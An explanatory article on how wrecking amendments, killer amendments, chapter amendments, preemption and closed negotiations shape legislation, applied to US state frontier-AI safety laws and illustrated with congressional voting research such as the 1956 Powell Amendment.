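# Wrecking amendments, poison pills and strategic drafting in AI safety legislation

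## How a bill is changed on its way to becoming law

A wrecking amendment is a change that an opponent proposes in order to make a bill fail, or to leave it useless if it passes. A poison pill is any provision, whether added later or present from the start, that makes a package unacceptable to people whose support it needs. Legislators, executives and lobbyists use both to defeat bills without voting them down. They also use quieter methods, such as removing the provisions that give a bill its effect, or postponing a law until something else replaces it. Drafters who expect these tactics try to write bills that can withstand them.

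Most of these tactics have been used on AI safety legislation within a few years. Here the term means laws that require developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, to guard against disasters such as an AI-assisted biological weapon. California enacted one in September 2025 and New York followed in December. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway et al., 2026) reports that Illinois became the third state in July 2026. Supporters and opponents of such laws often disagree about whether a given change wrecked the bill or rescued it. Following that argument requires knowing who can change a bill's text, at what stage, and whether the public can see it happen.

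### From committee to the second chamber

In the US Congress, only a member can introduce a bill, which then normally goes to a committee, where the chair has the most power. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025), the chair decides which bills get any attention. The chair also chooses whether the committee works from the bill as introduced or from a new draft, so a bill can change completely before anyone has voted on it. The committee then holds a markup, a meeting usually open to the public, where members propose and vote on amendments, including ones that replace the entire text. The committee only recommends these changes, and the full chamber has to adopt them.

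The House and Senate have very different rules for floor amendments. The House handles most bills under a fast procedure that allows no floor amendments and requires a two-thirds vote to pass. For other bills, the Rules Committee, where the majority party outnumbers the minority nine to four, typically lists the amendments that members may offer or bars them altogether. House amendments must also be on the subject of the bill, whereas senators can usually offer unrelated amendments to almost any bill. Ending debate in the Senate usually takes 60 votes. Poison pills are therefore much easier to offer in the Senate, since a hostile amendment in the House can generally be offered only if the majority party's leaders allow it.

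Both chambers must then agree on identical text. They either send versions back and forth or appoint a conference committee, whose members bargain partly in formal meetings and partly in private. Each chamber must accept or reject the committee's text without amending it.

State legislatures follow much the same route, with local variations. In California, the appropriations committees place any bill that would cost the state more than a set threshold, at most $150,000, on a "suspense file". Twice a year they rapidly announce which of the hundreds of bills on the file will move on, often with amendments, and which will go no further that year. The California Budget & Policy Center notes that the chairs typically do not explain these choices in public. A bill that passes its first house repeats the process in the other, and if the second house amends it, the first must vote again to accept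 the changes.

Bills usually die from inaction. *Where Bills Die in the U.S. Senate* (Volden and Wiseman, 2024) traced every bill that the House passed and sent to the Senate in the three Congresses from 2017 to 2023, more than 700 in each. The share that died with no Senate action was 56%, then 61%, then 56%, while only 2% to 5% died on the Senate floor. In each Congress, 28% became law on their own, and the share that became law as part of a larger package grew from 7% to 12%. These bills had already passed one chamber, and most bills never get that far. The next Congress enacted the fewest laws since at least the 1980s, according to Axios' *The 118th Congress passed the fewest bills in decades* (2024). An opponent can therefore defeat a bill by delaying it, without ever casting a recorded vote against it. A sponsor who wants to avoid this has reason to attach the bill to a larger package,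 which also contains other people's provisions.

### The order of voting

When a bill reaches the floor, members vote first on any amendment to an amendment, then on the amendment itself, then on the bill. The official compilation of House rulings, the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Deschler's Precedents, Volume 9, Chapter 27*, gives the order for the most complicated case, in which a member has also offered a substitute for the amendment. Members vote first on changes to the amendment, then on changes to the substitute, then on whether to adopt the substitute, and finally on the amendment as it then stands.

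In the last vote, members choose between the bill as amended and the status quo, the law as it stands if the bill fails. Suppose a bill requires AI developers to publish safety plans, and a member moves to add a right for injured people to sue. Members first vote on whether to add the right to sue, then on whether to pass the resulting bill. They never choose among the original bill, the amended bill and the status quo all at once, and if the amendment passes, they never vote on the original bill against the status quo.

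A member who wants no law still has a full vote on which version of the bill goes forward. They can vote sincerely, for the version they like better at that stage, or strategically, for the version that leads to the final result they prefer. The strategic choice may be the version most likely to be defeated later.

### Veto threats and chapter amendments

The President has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto a bill, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. Overrides are rare, so Congress usually accommodates the President's position beforehand, and veto threats change more text than vetoes do. California's legislature can also override a veto by two-thirds but almost never does. A President or governor cannot rewrite a safety bill but can name the changes that would earn a signature, and a sponsor without two-thirds support has to weigh those changes against getting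 no law.

In New York, this bargaining is a regular stage of lawmaking. The legislature passes most of its bills by June, but by long custom it holds them until the governor asks for them. MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, noted that the governor could put off a decision on the RAISE Act, New York's frontier-AI law, until New Year's Eve. A governor who dislikes part of a bill can veto it or agree to a chapter amendment, in which the governor signs the bill and the legislature promises to pass a second one in the new year making the changes the governor wanted.

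Reinvent Albany's *Everything You Ever Wanted to Know About “Chapter Amendments”* (2023), a guide by a group that campaigns for open government, describes how these amendments are made. The governor, the leaders of both houses and the bill's sponsors negotiate in private. When signing the bill, the governor usually publishes a memo with the general terms, sometimes without specifics. The public sees the actual wording only when the second bill appears. The promise to amend seems to be informal, though the group knew of no case in which anyone had stopped a chapter amendment. Until the second bill is signed, the original is the law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and its replacement text on March 27, 2026, so for three months New York had a statute on its books that its sponsors had already agreed to replace.

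*How the Governor Upends Bills Before Signing Them* (Bragg and Mellins 2024) found that Hochul has used the device on about one bill in seven, twice her predecessor's rate. She has vetoed about one in eight. Her party held enough seats to override her in three successive sessions but never tried. The article describes a bill to identify the owners of anonymous companies. Hochul's office had its public database removed, leaving the information only to law enforcement and regulators. Reinvent Albany, which had backed the bill, said it would have preferred a veto, so that the public could see what had happened. The sponsor, Senator Brad Hoylman-Sigal, thought a partial law was better than none, since it advances the issue and legislators can come back for the rest. Advocates quoted in the article doubted that they do, because campaigns lose energy once a law is signed. Sponsors of AI bills have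 faced the same choice between a weakened law and a veto.

### The EU trilogue

In the European Union, the Commission, which is the executive, writes the proposal. The elected Parliament and the Council, made up of ministers from the member governments, each settle a position on it. Before the final votes, negotiators from the three institutions bargain in a trilogue, which is closed to the public. They work from a table that sets the three versions side by side, with a fourth column for the compromise. The EU's General Court ruled in 2018 that Parliament could not refuse access to that column as a general rule, but outsiders still often depend on leaks.

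Parliament and Council must each approve the negotiated text, and either could reopen it. They seldom do, because any change would require further negotiation between them. In the Council, most laws need the support of at least 55% of the governments, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. A few large countries with one or two smaller allies can therefore block a text, including late in the talks, and countries used that power over foundation models in the EU's AI Act.

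### Preemption: floors and ceilings

Congress can also override an American state law, because the US Constitution makes federal law supreme. This is called preemption, and how much state law it displaces depends on the wording of the federal law. A federal floor sets a minimum and lets states go further, as with the minimum wage, which many states set above the federal level. A federal ceiling forbids states to go further. Federal meat inspection law, for example, bars states from adding their own requirements for how slaughterhouses operate.

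Congress has considered more than one kind of limit on state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on those laws from a budget bill. The moratorium would have blocked state laws without putting federal safety rules in their place. A bipartisan discussion draft from mid-2026, the Great American AI Act, is narrower. For three years it would block state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, and it would replace them with federal duties modelled on those laws, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026). States could still regulate how companies offer and use AI systems after release. The Forum expects the line between development and use to be hard to draw, because a law about chatbots may well require a company to train its model differently.

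States have written their laws with federal preemption in mind. Under its own terms, California's SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. It also overrides any rule on catastrophic risk from frontier developers that a California city or county has adopted since the start of 2025.

### The five working parts of a frontier-AI law

The table below lists what these laws contain, to make it easier to describe what a change did to one of them. Its entries come from the text of SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an archive of AI laws, and from the RAISE Act's chapter amendment, New York State Senate bill S. 8828. The threshold of 10^26 refers to the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model.

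| Working part | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations; heavier duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Same thresholds |
| What they must do | Write, implement and comply with a safety framework covering dangerous capabilities, mitigations and security | Same, but the framework must describe the company's handling "in detail" |
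| What they must disclose | The framework; a report with each new model; critical safety incidents within 15 days | Same documents; critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Who checks | The Office of Emergency Services receives reports; whistleblowers have protection | An office in the Department of Financial Services, at the large developers' expense |
| What happens on breach | Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation | Attorney General can seek up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

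A small edit to one part of a bill can disable another. In both states, the developer writes its own framework, and the Attorney General can sue a large developer for breaking it. If an amendment deleted the words "comply with" and the corresponding penalty, the company would only have to publish a document. If an amendment raised the revenue threshold far enough, all the duties would stay in the text but apply to no one.

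The fourth part, outside audits, has been the least stable. The Illinois law requires developers to hire an outside auditor every year from 2028, a duty that the law firm Latham & Watkins (2026) says is missing from the other two state laws. California's legislature added an audit duty to SB 53 in July 2025 but removed it before the bill reached the governor, according to *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), a comparison of nine frontier-AI frameworks by the Washington think tank CSIS.

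AI safety bills attract these tactics partly because they bind so few firms. MultiState listed five for the original RAISE Act: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI and Meta. Each has the money and the motive to contest every line, and CSIS found largely the same companies advising governments on all the frameworks it compared. Small changes to the bills' technical definitions also matter a great deal. Using public estimates from May 2026, CSIS counted three models above 10^26 operations and about fifteen more between 10^25, the EU's threshold for its strictest duties, and 10^26. Both counts have surely risen since, but few legislators could say offhand what changing one digit of the exponent would do. State, federal and EU rules also compete, so anyone who finds a bill too strict can propose a milder text from elsewhere. City & State (2025) reported that Hochul did this when she opened the RAISE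 Act talks with a near copy of California's law. The objections may still be sincere. Either a careful drafter or a hostile lobbyist could have made the complaint in Hochul's signing memo, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), that the original bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity".

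## Killer amendments: the theory and the voting record

Legislators often accuse one another of offering killer amendments, but proven cases are scarce. A killer amendment must cause the defeat of a bill that a majority supported. Many bills fail after legislators add an unwelcome amendment, but some would have failed anyway, so political scientists needed a definition that excludes them.

Finocchiaro and Jenkins (2006), in *In Search of Killer Amendments in the Modern Congress*, use three conditions. Let B stand for the bill, AB for the amended bill and SQ for the status quo. In a straight majority vote between each pair:

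1. B would beat SQ.
2. AB would beat B.
3. SQ would beat AB.

If the original bill would have lost to the status quo anyway, the amendment did not kill it. If the original bill would beat the amended bill, members reject the amendment and go on to pass the original. If the amended bill would beat the status quo, it becomes law, so the amendment may have gutted the bill but did not kill it.

Together the conditions form a cycle in which B beats SQ, SQ beats AB, and AB beats B. A group can produce this cycle even when each member's ranking is consistent, because a different majority forms for each pair. The Marquis de Condorcet noticed this in 1785. According to *Minority Rights in Majoritarian Institutions* (Roust 2005), a doctoral thesis on the rules of the US House, Charles Plott proved in 1967 that once a decision involves more than one issue, almost any set of preferences leaves every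 option losing to some other option.

### A killer amendment, vote by vote

Suppose again that a bill would require AI developers to publish safety plans, and that an amendment would let injured people sue. Three legislators will decide.

| Legislator | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, the moderate | B (plans only) | SQ (no law) | AB (plans and lawsuits) |
| 2, the reformer | AB (plans and lawsuits) | B (plans only) | SQ (no law) |
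| 3, the opponent | SQ (no law) | AB (plans and lawsuits) | B (plans only) |

The moderate wants the plans but thinks the lawsuits would do more harm than the plans would do good. The reformer wants as much as possible. The opponent wants no law, but thinks that if one passes, victims should get something out of it.

Without an amendment, the bill passes 2–1 with the votes of the moderate and the reformer. The opponent therefore moves to add the right to sue. In the first vote, AB against B, the reformer and the opponent both prefer AB, and the amendment carries 2–1. In the second vote, AB against SQ, the moderate prefers no law to the amended bill and joins the opponent, so the bill fails 2–1. By proposing the amendment and then voting against the amended bill, the opponent keeps the status quo, which is the reformer's least preferred outcome.

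The reformer could have prevented this by voting against the amendment, despite agreeing with it. AB was going to lose the second vote, so voting for AB in the first was in practice voting for SQ. If the reformer had voted against the amendment, B would have won both votes 2–1, and the safety plans would have become law. Finocchiaro and Jenkins make the general point that a bill's supporters can always defeat a killer amendment if they vote strategically.

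That result depends on the rule that members vote on the status quo last. Suppose instead that they first chose between AB and SQ, then put the winner against B. The opponent knows that SQ would lose to B, the opponent's last choice, but that AB would beat B. So the opponent votes for AB in the first vote, and the plans and the lawsuits both become law. The three legislators have the same preferences as before and all still vote strategically, so the different result comes only from the order of the votes. Roust describes proofs from the 1980s that strategic voting reduces the power of whoever sets the agenda but does not remove it.

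### Why members fall for it

If strategic voting always works, no killer amendment should ever succeed. There are two main explanations for why some might.

The simpler explanation is uncertainty about how the moderate will vote on the amended bill. If the reformer wrongly believes that the moderate will accept the lawsuits, voting for the amendment looks sensible but kills the bill. Keith Krehbiel and Douglas Rivers raised this possibility in 1990. Finocchiaro and Jenkins accept that it could happen but think it matters little in Congress, where party leaders and senior colleagues soon tell everyone which amendments are dangerous. That assumption is reasonable for a long-running fight over school funding or abortion, but less safe for a state legislature handling its first bill on frontier AI, where few members may know which clauses the swing legislators care about.

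The other explanation is that members know what the amendment would do to the bill and vote for it anyway. To save the bill, a legislator who has campaigned for years for the right to sue would have to vote against that right on the record, then explain to voters that this was the way to get a safety law. That argument involves two votes, a prediction about colleagues and a claim about what would otherwise have happened, while an opponent at the next election needs only to say that the member voted against victims. Rather than risk the voters' trust, the member may vote sincerely and let the bill die. All five successful killer amendments that earlier scholars had documented were of this kind.

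William Riker, the political scientist who did most to develop the idea, thought politicians looked for such situations on purpose. He coined the word "heresthetics" for the art of arranging a choice so that one's own side wins it. In Riker's account, people who are losing on one issue search for a second issue that divides the winners. That issue has to matter so much to some of the bill's supporters that they cannot risk a strategic vote on it. To protect the bill, the majority's leaders can keep the amendment off the floor, or enough of its members can vote it down.

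### Opponents who vote for a stricter bill

A killer amendment requires a second issue only if everyone votes sincerely. If the options lie on a single line from no regulation to very strict regulation, and each legislator prefers the option closest to their own position, the median legislator is on the winning side of every vote. For a killer amendment to work, that legislator would have to prefer the bill to the status quo, the amended bill to the bill, and the status quo to the amended bill. Consistent preferences rule this out, so sincere voters will never adopt a killer amendment when there is only one issue.

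Strategic opponents can still get a killer amendment adopted. Suppose the third legislator instead ranks SQ first, then B, then AB, and so dislikes a law with lawsuits even more than a law without them. If this opponent voted sincerely, the right to sue would fail and the original bill would pass. Instead the opponent joins the reformer in voting for the amendment, which carries 2–1, and the moderate then helps to defeat the stricter bill. Political scientists call this "ends against the middle" voting. The reformer can again stop it by voting no on the amendment.

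In 1997, Keith Poole and Howard Rosenthal looked for killer amendments in congressional votes and found little sign that they were common. But the tactic fits AI safety bills well because their provisions are easy to make stricter or milder. For example, a lower computing threshold covers more developers, and a higher penalty costs them more. A legislator who has always opposed AI regulation can vote to make such a bill stricter, then cite its strictness as the reason for voting against it.

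James Enelow's 1981 article on strategic voting paired killer amendments with their opposite, the saving amendment, which rescues a bill that would otherwise lose. Suppose the AI bill starts out with a right to sue, and the moderate moves to strike that right. If everyone votes sincerely, the moderate and the opponent remove the right to sue, and the moderate and the reformer then pass the rest of the bill. But the opponent does better to vote against the amendment. If the reformer also votes against it, to keep the right to sue, the amendment fails and the bill loses on the final vote. The reformer can save the bill only by voting for the amendment.

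This example has the same three legislators and the same two versions as the ends-against-the-middle example, but the bill starts with the other version. Adding the right to sue would have been a killer amendment there, so removing it here is a saving amendment. When a sponsor gives up a strong provision, observers therefore have to ask whether the bill could have passed with it, and they can seldom tell because the votes that would settle the question never take place.

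### The Powell Amendment

Scholars have argued more about the Powell amendment of 1956 than about any other. The House was considering a $1.6 billion bill to help build schools, which according to *Time* would have paid for 300,000 classrooms over four years. Two years earlier, in *Brown v. Board of Education*, the Supreme Court had ruled segregated public schools unconstitutional, and much of the South was refusing to comply. Adam Clayton Powell Jr., a Black Democrat from Manhattan, proposed to deny the money to any state that defied the Court.

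Powell wanted desegregation and had been less willing than others in his party to settle for promises, so he was not an obvious saboteur. The U.S. House of Representatives' *The Uphill Battle for Civil Rights on Capitol Hill* recounts that when William Dawson, a fellow Black congressman, praised President Truman's civil rights record, Powell was more reluctant to celebrate it.

On July 5, 1956, the House adopted the amendment by 225 to 192, according to *84th Congress > House > Vote 122* in Voteview's archive of congressional roll calls. Voteview also records that members then rejected, by 158 to 262, a motion to replace the bill with the Eisenhower administration's programme. The bill lost the final vote, 194 to 224. If 17 of the amendment's 225 supporters had voted against it, the amendment would have failed.

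Riker saw this as a real-life version of the three-legislator example. Southern Democrats were the moderates, who wanted the school money but preferred no bill to one that enforced desegregation. Northern Democrats were the reformers, who wanted both. Conservative Republicans were the opponents. They objected to federal aid for schools but joined the northern Democrats to adopt Powell's amendment, then joined the southern Democrats to defeat the bill. Time gave a less tidy account that week, calling the amendment the trigger but blaming the defeat on both the Democrats' split over race and conservative Republicans' dislike of federal aid.

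Riker's account changed over the years, as Mackie (2003) describes in *Assuming irrational actors*, a chapter of a book that disputes much of Riker's work. In the first version, either the House's honest preferences formed a cycle, or opponents of school aid had voted for the amendment strategically to sink the bill. Riker later dropped the cycle and revised both the claim about strategic voting and his estimates of how many members held each view. To explain why northern Democrats had not voted strategically in return, he argued that their constituents would not have accepted it.

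Critics have mainly attacked the assumption that the school bill had a majority before Powell's amendment. Krehbiel and Rivers questioned it in 1990, John Gilmour in 2001 in an article subtitled "An Obituary", and Mackie in 2003. If most southern Democrats opposed federal school aid from the beginning, the bill would have lost even without the amendment. Whether the unamended bill had a majority is the hardest of the three conditions to check, since no roll call tested it.

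Mackie's other argument concerns 1957, when the House took up another school bill and another anti-segregation amendment. This time, the same legislators who had failed to vote strategically in 1956 voted the amendment down. If their constituents made a strategic vote impossible in 1956, it is hard to see why they allowed one a year later. The bill died anyway. According to *1957-1960 Congressional Action on Civil Rights Legislation*, a chronology in the papers of Clarence Mitchell, a leading civil rights lobbyist, members defeated the amendment and then struck out the enacting clause, the opening words without which a bill has no legal force. The 1957 bill failed even without a desegregation clause, which gives some reason to doubt that the 1956 bill could have passed without one.

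The best evidence for Riker's side came from party archives. Party leaders take whip counts before important votes, and Evans, in *Growing the vote*, describes these as private polls of their members. Finocchiaro and Jenkins report that Lawrence Evans and colleagues (2003) found the count for the 1956 bill. A substantial number of southern Democrats had answered "yes" or "leaning yes" when asked how they would vote on the bill without any amendment, enough for it to pass easily. Evans and colleagues concluded that a voting cycle had occurred in the House and that the Powell Amendment killed the bill, and Finocchiaro and Jenkins agree.

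A promise to a party whip carries less political risk than a public vote, and some of the southerners who were "leaning yes" may have expected never to have to vote that way. Even so, the count is direct evidence about the 1956 bill, while the 1957 vote was on a different bill. The two findings are also compatible, since the amendment may well have killed the bill in 1956 and Mackie may still be right that northern members were freer to vote strategically than Riker thought. Once the first bill had failed in public, those members could also explain their votes more easily at home by pointing to the defeat.

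Members had to keep explaining themselves for years. In 1960 the House adopted Powell's condition again, on a different school construction bill, by 218 to 181, according to Voteview. This time it passed the amended bill, but the bill never became law. In a 1961 Senate debate on school aid, printed in the Congressional Record, Jacob Javits of New York admitted that voting on an integration amendment was not easy for people who had spent years fighting for civil rights. Another senator argued that members could justify voting no because education weakens prejudice, so a school bill would help integration even without the amendment. Such an argument can protect a strategic vote if voters accept it.

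### Counting the cases

The Powell Amendment was one of three successful killer amendments that Riker and then Poole and Rosenthal had identified. The best known of the other two was the Wilmot Proviso of the 1840s, which would have banned slavery in territory taken from Mexico. *Investigating the Incidence of Killer Amendments in Congress* (Jenkins and Munger 2003) added two from the years after the Civil War. One of them, an amendment to a bill that would have given money to the College of William and Mary, is unusually well documented because the House voted on the original bill, without the amendment, two months after the amended version failed. All five amendments dealt with race.

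Jenkins and Munger explained this with three conditions under which a member will feel unable to vote strategically. The amendment has to divide the majority party, and it often comes from a dissident member of that party. The issue has to be prominent enough that constituents watch the vote. The argument has to be one that people grasp at gut level without following politics closely. Race met all three conditions for most of American history.

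Much of the text of an AI safety bill is poor material for a killer amendment. Few voters will punish a legislator for opposing a change in a threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 training operations, so the bill's supporters can safely vote such an amendment down. Amendments about children, jobs or the right to sue would be much harder to oppose. Someone who wanted to kill a frontier-AI bill on the floor would probably choose one of those subjects, even if it had little to do with catastrophic risk.

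Wilkerson (1999), in *“Killer” Amendments in Congress*, made the first systematic count of killer amendments. He collected 76 amendments from 1993 to 1996 that members of Congress had called killers, whereas earlier scholars had started from famous defeats. He traced each bill's history in the archives and could not attribute any bill's defeat to the amendment. He also compared the votes with each member's usual voting record and found that identifiable strategic voting was extremely rare.

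If an amendment meets all three conditions and everybody votes sincerely, the bill dies. These bills did not die that way, and there was little sign that strategic voting had saved them, so most of the amendments called killers probably never met the conditions. Either a majority did not want them, or the bill could survive with them in it. Calling an amendment a killer is also a good way to argue against it. A moderate who dislikes a provision has an incentive to predict that it will sink the bill, and colleagues cannot easily check the prediction. Sponsors of AI bills hear the same warning about strict provisions, and the record gives them some reason to ask for a vote count before they believe it.

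Finocchiaro and Jenkins covered a much longer period, examining every recorded House vote from 1953 to 2004 and eliminating cases in stages. The figures below come from their 2006 working paper, a version of which appeared in *Legislative Studies Quarterly* in 2008.

| Stage | Measures remaining |
|---|---|
| Defeated on a recorded final vote | 134 |
| Of those, amended by a recorded vote before the defeat | 26 |
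| Voting pattern consistent with a second issue | 20 |
| Possible killer, after a closer look at the coalitions | 8 |
| Likely killer, after a study of each case | 5 at most |

The middle stages rely on NOMINATE, a statistical method that places members on a two-dimensional map based on their voting records. The first dimension runs roughly from liberal to conservative, and the second captures disputes that cut across the parties, which in the 1950s meant mainly race. A killer amendment adds a new issue to a bill, so the final vote should depend on members' positions in both dimensions. Six of the 26 cases failed this first test. In two of them, only the liberal-conservative dimension mattered throughout, which suggests that the amendment only made the bill stronger or weaker.

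Finocchiaro and Jenkins then checked how well the map predicted each vote. Strategic votes look like errors on a map of sincere preferences, so a killer amendment should produce more errors on the amendment vote than on the final vote, when nobody has a reason to vote strategically. They also compared cutting lines, the lines across the map that best separate the members who voted yes from those who voted no. The lines for an amendment and its bill run parallel if both votes divide the House in the same way, and cross if they don't. For the Powell Amendment and the school bill, they crossed at about 30 degrees. For a forest bill from the late 1990s, they were almost exactly parallel, which is strong evidence that its amendment was not a killer amendment, although it had passed the earlier tests.

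On this statistical evidence, Finocchiaro and Jenkins rated only the Powell case a likely killer. Seven others remained possible. Four met the same expectations less strongly, and for the other three, the map predicted the votes somewhat less well than expected. Finocchiaro and Jenkins then turned to press reports and floor debates, and ruled some of the seven out because the bills had failed for ordinary reasons. According to contemporary accounts, a 1979 budget resolution failed because party discipline broke down and some members missed a late-night vote. A 2004 budget enforcement bill had never had enough votes to pass, so no amendment could have caused its defeat.

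Four cases stayed on the list. One of the strongest is a 1974 bill to amend the Sugar Act. Two Michigan Democrats added wage protections for sugar workers, although the chair of the Agriculture Committee had warned members not to "make a social welfare program out of it". Republicans who might have voted for a plain sugar bill refused to support this one, and it lost 175 to 209. In 1983 the House amended a spending bill to ban abortion coverage in government health benefits, except where the mother's life was in danger. Republicans opposed the bill with or without the ban. Liberal Democrats who would otherwise have supported the bill did not, and it failed. The cutting lines for the votes on the amendment and the bill crossed at nearly a right angle.

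A case from 1977 looks weaker. The House amended a budget resolution to increase defence spending, and liberal Democrats abandoned the resolution. But it lost 84 to 320, and Republicans were unlikely to support a Democratic budget anyway, so it is hard to be confident that the original version had a majority.

Finocchiaro and Jenkins think the sponsors in 1977 and 1983 may well have cared more about defence and abortion than about defeating the bills. Whether an amendment counts as a killer amendment depends only on what would have happened without it, not on the sponsor's motive.

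These newer cases involve wages, defence and abortion, so they break the earlier pattern in which every killer amendment was about race. They still fit the pattern of a split majority, since each amendment either divided the Democratic majority or drove away outside votes it needed. Even if all five are killer amendments, they account for fewer than 4% of the 134 defeats over 52 years.

### What roll calls leave out

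Both counts include a killer amendment only if someone offered it and the chamber voted on it. Finocchiaro and Jenkins point out that leaders may never schedule a bill because they fear the amendment it will attract, or may buy off the member who threatens to offer it. In both cases the tactic has worked without a roll-call vote, so the cases in the data differ systematically from those left out, which is a selection effect.

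The school construction bill almost became a hidden case of this kind. The Harvard Crimson's *The Powell Amendment*, published in March 1956, reported that the bill, which had seemed certain to pass quickly, was stuck in the House Rules Committee because of the amendment Powell planned to offer. The bill reached the floor four months later. If it had stayed in committee, the amendment would still have stopped it, but political scientists would have had no floor votes to count.

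House rules also kept some cases out of the voting record. Until the early 1970s, the House took no recorded votes on amendments in the Committee of the Whole, where it does most of its amending. Of the 26 cases that Finocchiaro and Jenkins began with, only the Powell Amendment dates from before 1971, which may reflect how the House kept records more than how its members behaved.

The likely killer amendments in the House all date from before the mid-1980s. Finocchiaro and Jenkins connect this to the majority party's tighter control over amendments since then. They argue that killer amendments succeed when leaders let a dissident from their own side offer one on the floor, and that leaders have become better at preventing this. McKissick (2024), in *Legislating Under Restrictive Rules in the United States House of Representatives*, calls the modern House a hollow chamber, whose ordinary members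 vote for rules that take away their own power to amend.

Even so, this control is incomplete. *The best system is to have one party govern and the other party watch* (Jenkins, Monroe and Provins, 2023) examines bills on which majority leaders had taken a whip count, usually a sign that they were unsure of their votes. On those bills, the House was more likely to vote on amendments that the minority wanted and to adopt amendments that most of the majority opposed. When leaders may need the minority's votes, the minority can demand a chance to amend in return. An AI safety bill that divides the majority party would be in this position.

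The Senate has no equivalent of the House's special rules, and *Interbranch Warfare*, an article on amendments in the two chambers, notes that scholars have reported sharp increases in the number offered on the Senate floor. The majority leader has a cruder way to block other senators' amendments, which is to "fill the amendment tree" by offering amendments until the rules allow no more. According to the R Street Institute (2018), a think tank, Mitch McConnell did this in March 2015 to get a vote on a "clean" bill to fund the Department of Homeland Security, and other Republicans criticized him. Members of both parties objected when he barred amendments to a surveillance law that June, and Senator Rand Paul retaliated by withholding consent, which the Senate relies on to do business quickly.

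Leaders who shut out killer amendments also shut out ones that would save or improve a bill. They can protect a bill they favour or insist on a version that its supporters had hoped to change. The argument over the text then takes place earlier and in private. The studies by Wilkerson and by Finocchiaro and Jenkins cover neither those negotiations nor the state legislatures that have passed the American frontier-AI laws. They give good reason to doubt claims that a particular amendment is certain to kill a bill, but much less reason to think that the threat of such an amendment has no effect.

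## Telling a wrecking amendment from an honest one

A killer amendment is defined by its effect on the vote, while the British term "wrecking amendment" refers to the mover's aim of making the bill fail or leaving it useless. Powell's amendment probably killed the school bill, but it was not a wrecking amendment in this sense, because Powell wanted schools desegregated. An attempt to wreck a bill can also fail, and the bill can become law with the amendment in it.

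A weakening amendment is one that reduces what a bill requires, whatever its mover's motive. An amendment deleting the audit duty from a frontier-AI bill could be a sponsor's concession to win votes or an opponent's attempt to make the law ineffective, with identical wording.

A reasoned amendment openly opposes a bill without changing its text. Westminster parliaments debate a bill's general principles at second reading, and a member who opposes them can move that the house decline to give the bill that reading, with reasons. If the house agrees, the bill goes no further, according to the *Companion to the Standing Orders* (2013), the House of Lords' guide to its own procedure. In 1998 the Lords rejected a bill on European elections this way, but the Commons passed it anyway under the Parliament Acts, which allow it to override the Lords. The purpose of a wrecking amendment, unlike that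 of a reasoned amendment, has to be inferred, and there are three common ways of testing for one.

### Would the mover vote for the result?

The obvious test is whether the legislator proposing the amendment would vote for the amended bill. If a legislator insists that an AI safety bill needs a right to sue, but would vote against the bill even with that right, colleagues have reason to be suspicious.

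But nobody can see a motive, and the test also flags honest members. A member who opposes a bill but expects it to pass may want to make it less bad. For example, Charlie Falconer, who sponsored the UK's assisted dying bill in the Lords, said MPs had accepted more than 30 amendments from members who had voted against it, according to Hansard's *Terminally Ill Adults (End of Life) Bill* (2026), the official record of the debate. The bill would have let terminally ill adults in England and Wales get medical help to end their lives. Some members propose amendments they don't want to pass. *Part 4*, the Scottish Parliament's guidance on amendments, describes "probing amendments", which members propose only to get an issue debated.

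A fairer test is whether the mover would still want the amendment if the bill were certain to pass. A sincere opponent would, and most wreckers would not. But the test misses wreckers who believe in the amendment and also hope it sinks the bill. In the three-legislator example, the opponent preferred a law with lawsuits to a law without them, but moved the amendment to get no law at all.

### Can the bill still do its job?

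The Scottish guidance defines a wrecking amendment as any change that would "reverse, substantially alter or render ineffective" one of a bill's main purposes, and the definition doesn't mention motive. *Amendments to Bills* (2026), guidance from the Senedd, the Welsh parliament, uses the same words and gives the example of a provision due to start two months after the bill becomes law. An amendment to start it after 20 years instead would leave the duty's wording unchanged but almost certainly defeat its aim.

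Few cases are that clear, because people disagree about what a bill is for. Suppose a bill makes AI developers liable for disasters, and an amendment replaces liability with a duty to publish safety plans. The amendment swaps one method for another if the bill's purpose is to reduce the risk of disaster, but it defeats the bill if the purpose is to make developers pay for the harm they cause. Under the Scottish guidance, a method can be this fundamental to a bill. For example, if a bill discourages an activity by making it a crime, an amendment that tries to discourage it some other way may count as wrecking.

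Whether an amendment is a wrecking one also depends on what else is in the bill. Under both sets of guidance, members can sometimes remove one purpose from a bill that has three or more, but not normally from a bill that has only one or two. The Senedd gives the example of a farming bill that also changed the rules on tree felling, and says that deleting the tree-felling provisions would have been acceptable. This matters to sponsors who attach an AI safety bill to a larger package to get it passed, because cutting the safety provisions from a package looks like ordinary editing, while the same cut to a separate bill would leave nothing.

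### Would the chair rule it out?

In Scotland and Wales, a presiding officer or committee chair can refuse a wrecking amendment. Members vote for a bill's general principles before they can amend it, so opponents of those principles should vote no then or at the end. In the House of Commons, the chair may refuse an amendment that would make a bill unworkable or contradictory, according to the explainer *How are bills amended by parliament?* The Speaker also has a general power to choose which amendments MPs consider at the later report stage, under the standing order in the House of Commons' *Selection of amendments* (2022).

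A ruling from the chair applies the effect test rather than guessing at motives, but it still requires judgment. The Senedd's guidance says that its tests will probably always involve "a degree of subjectivity". The presiding officer does not have to give reasons, and members have no formal right of appeal. The rule against wrecking amendments also leaves other ways to destroy a bill. The NSW Parliament's procedural text *Consideration in Detail* records a ruling that members may vote down clauses even if that destroys the bill.

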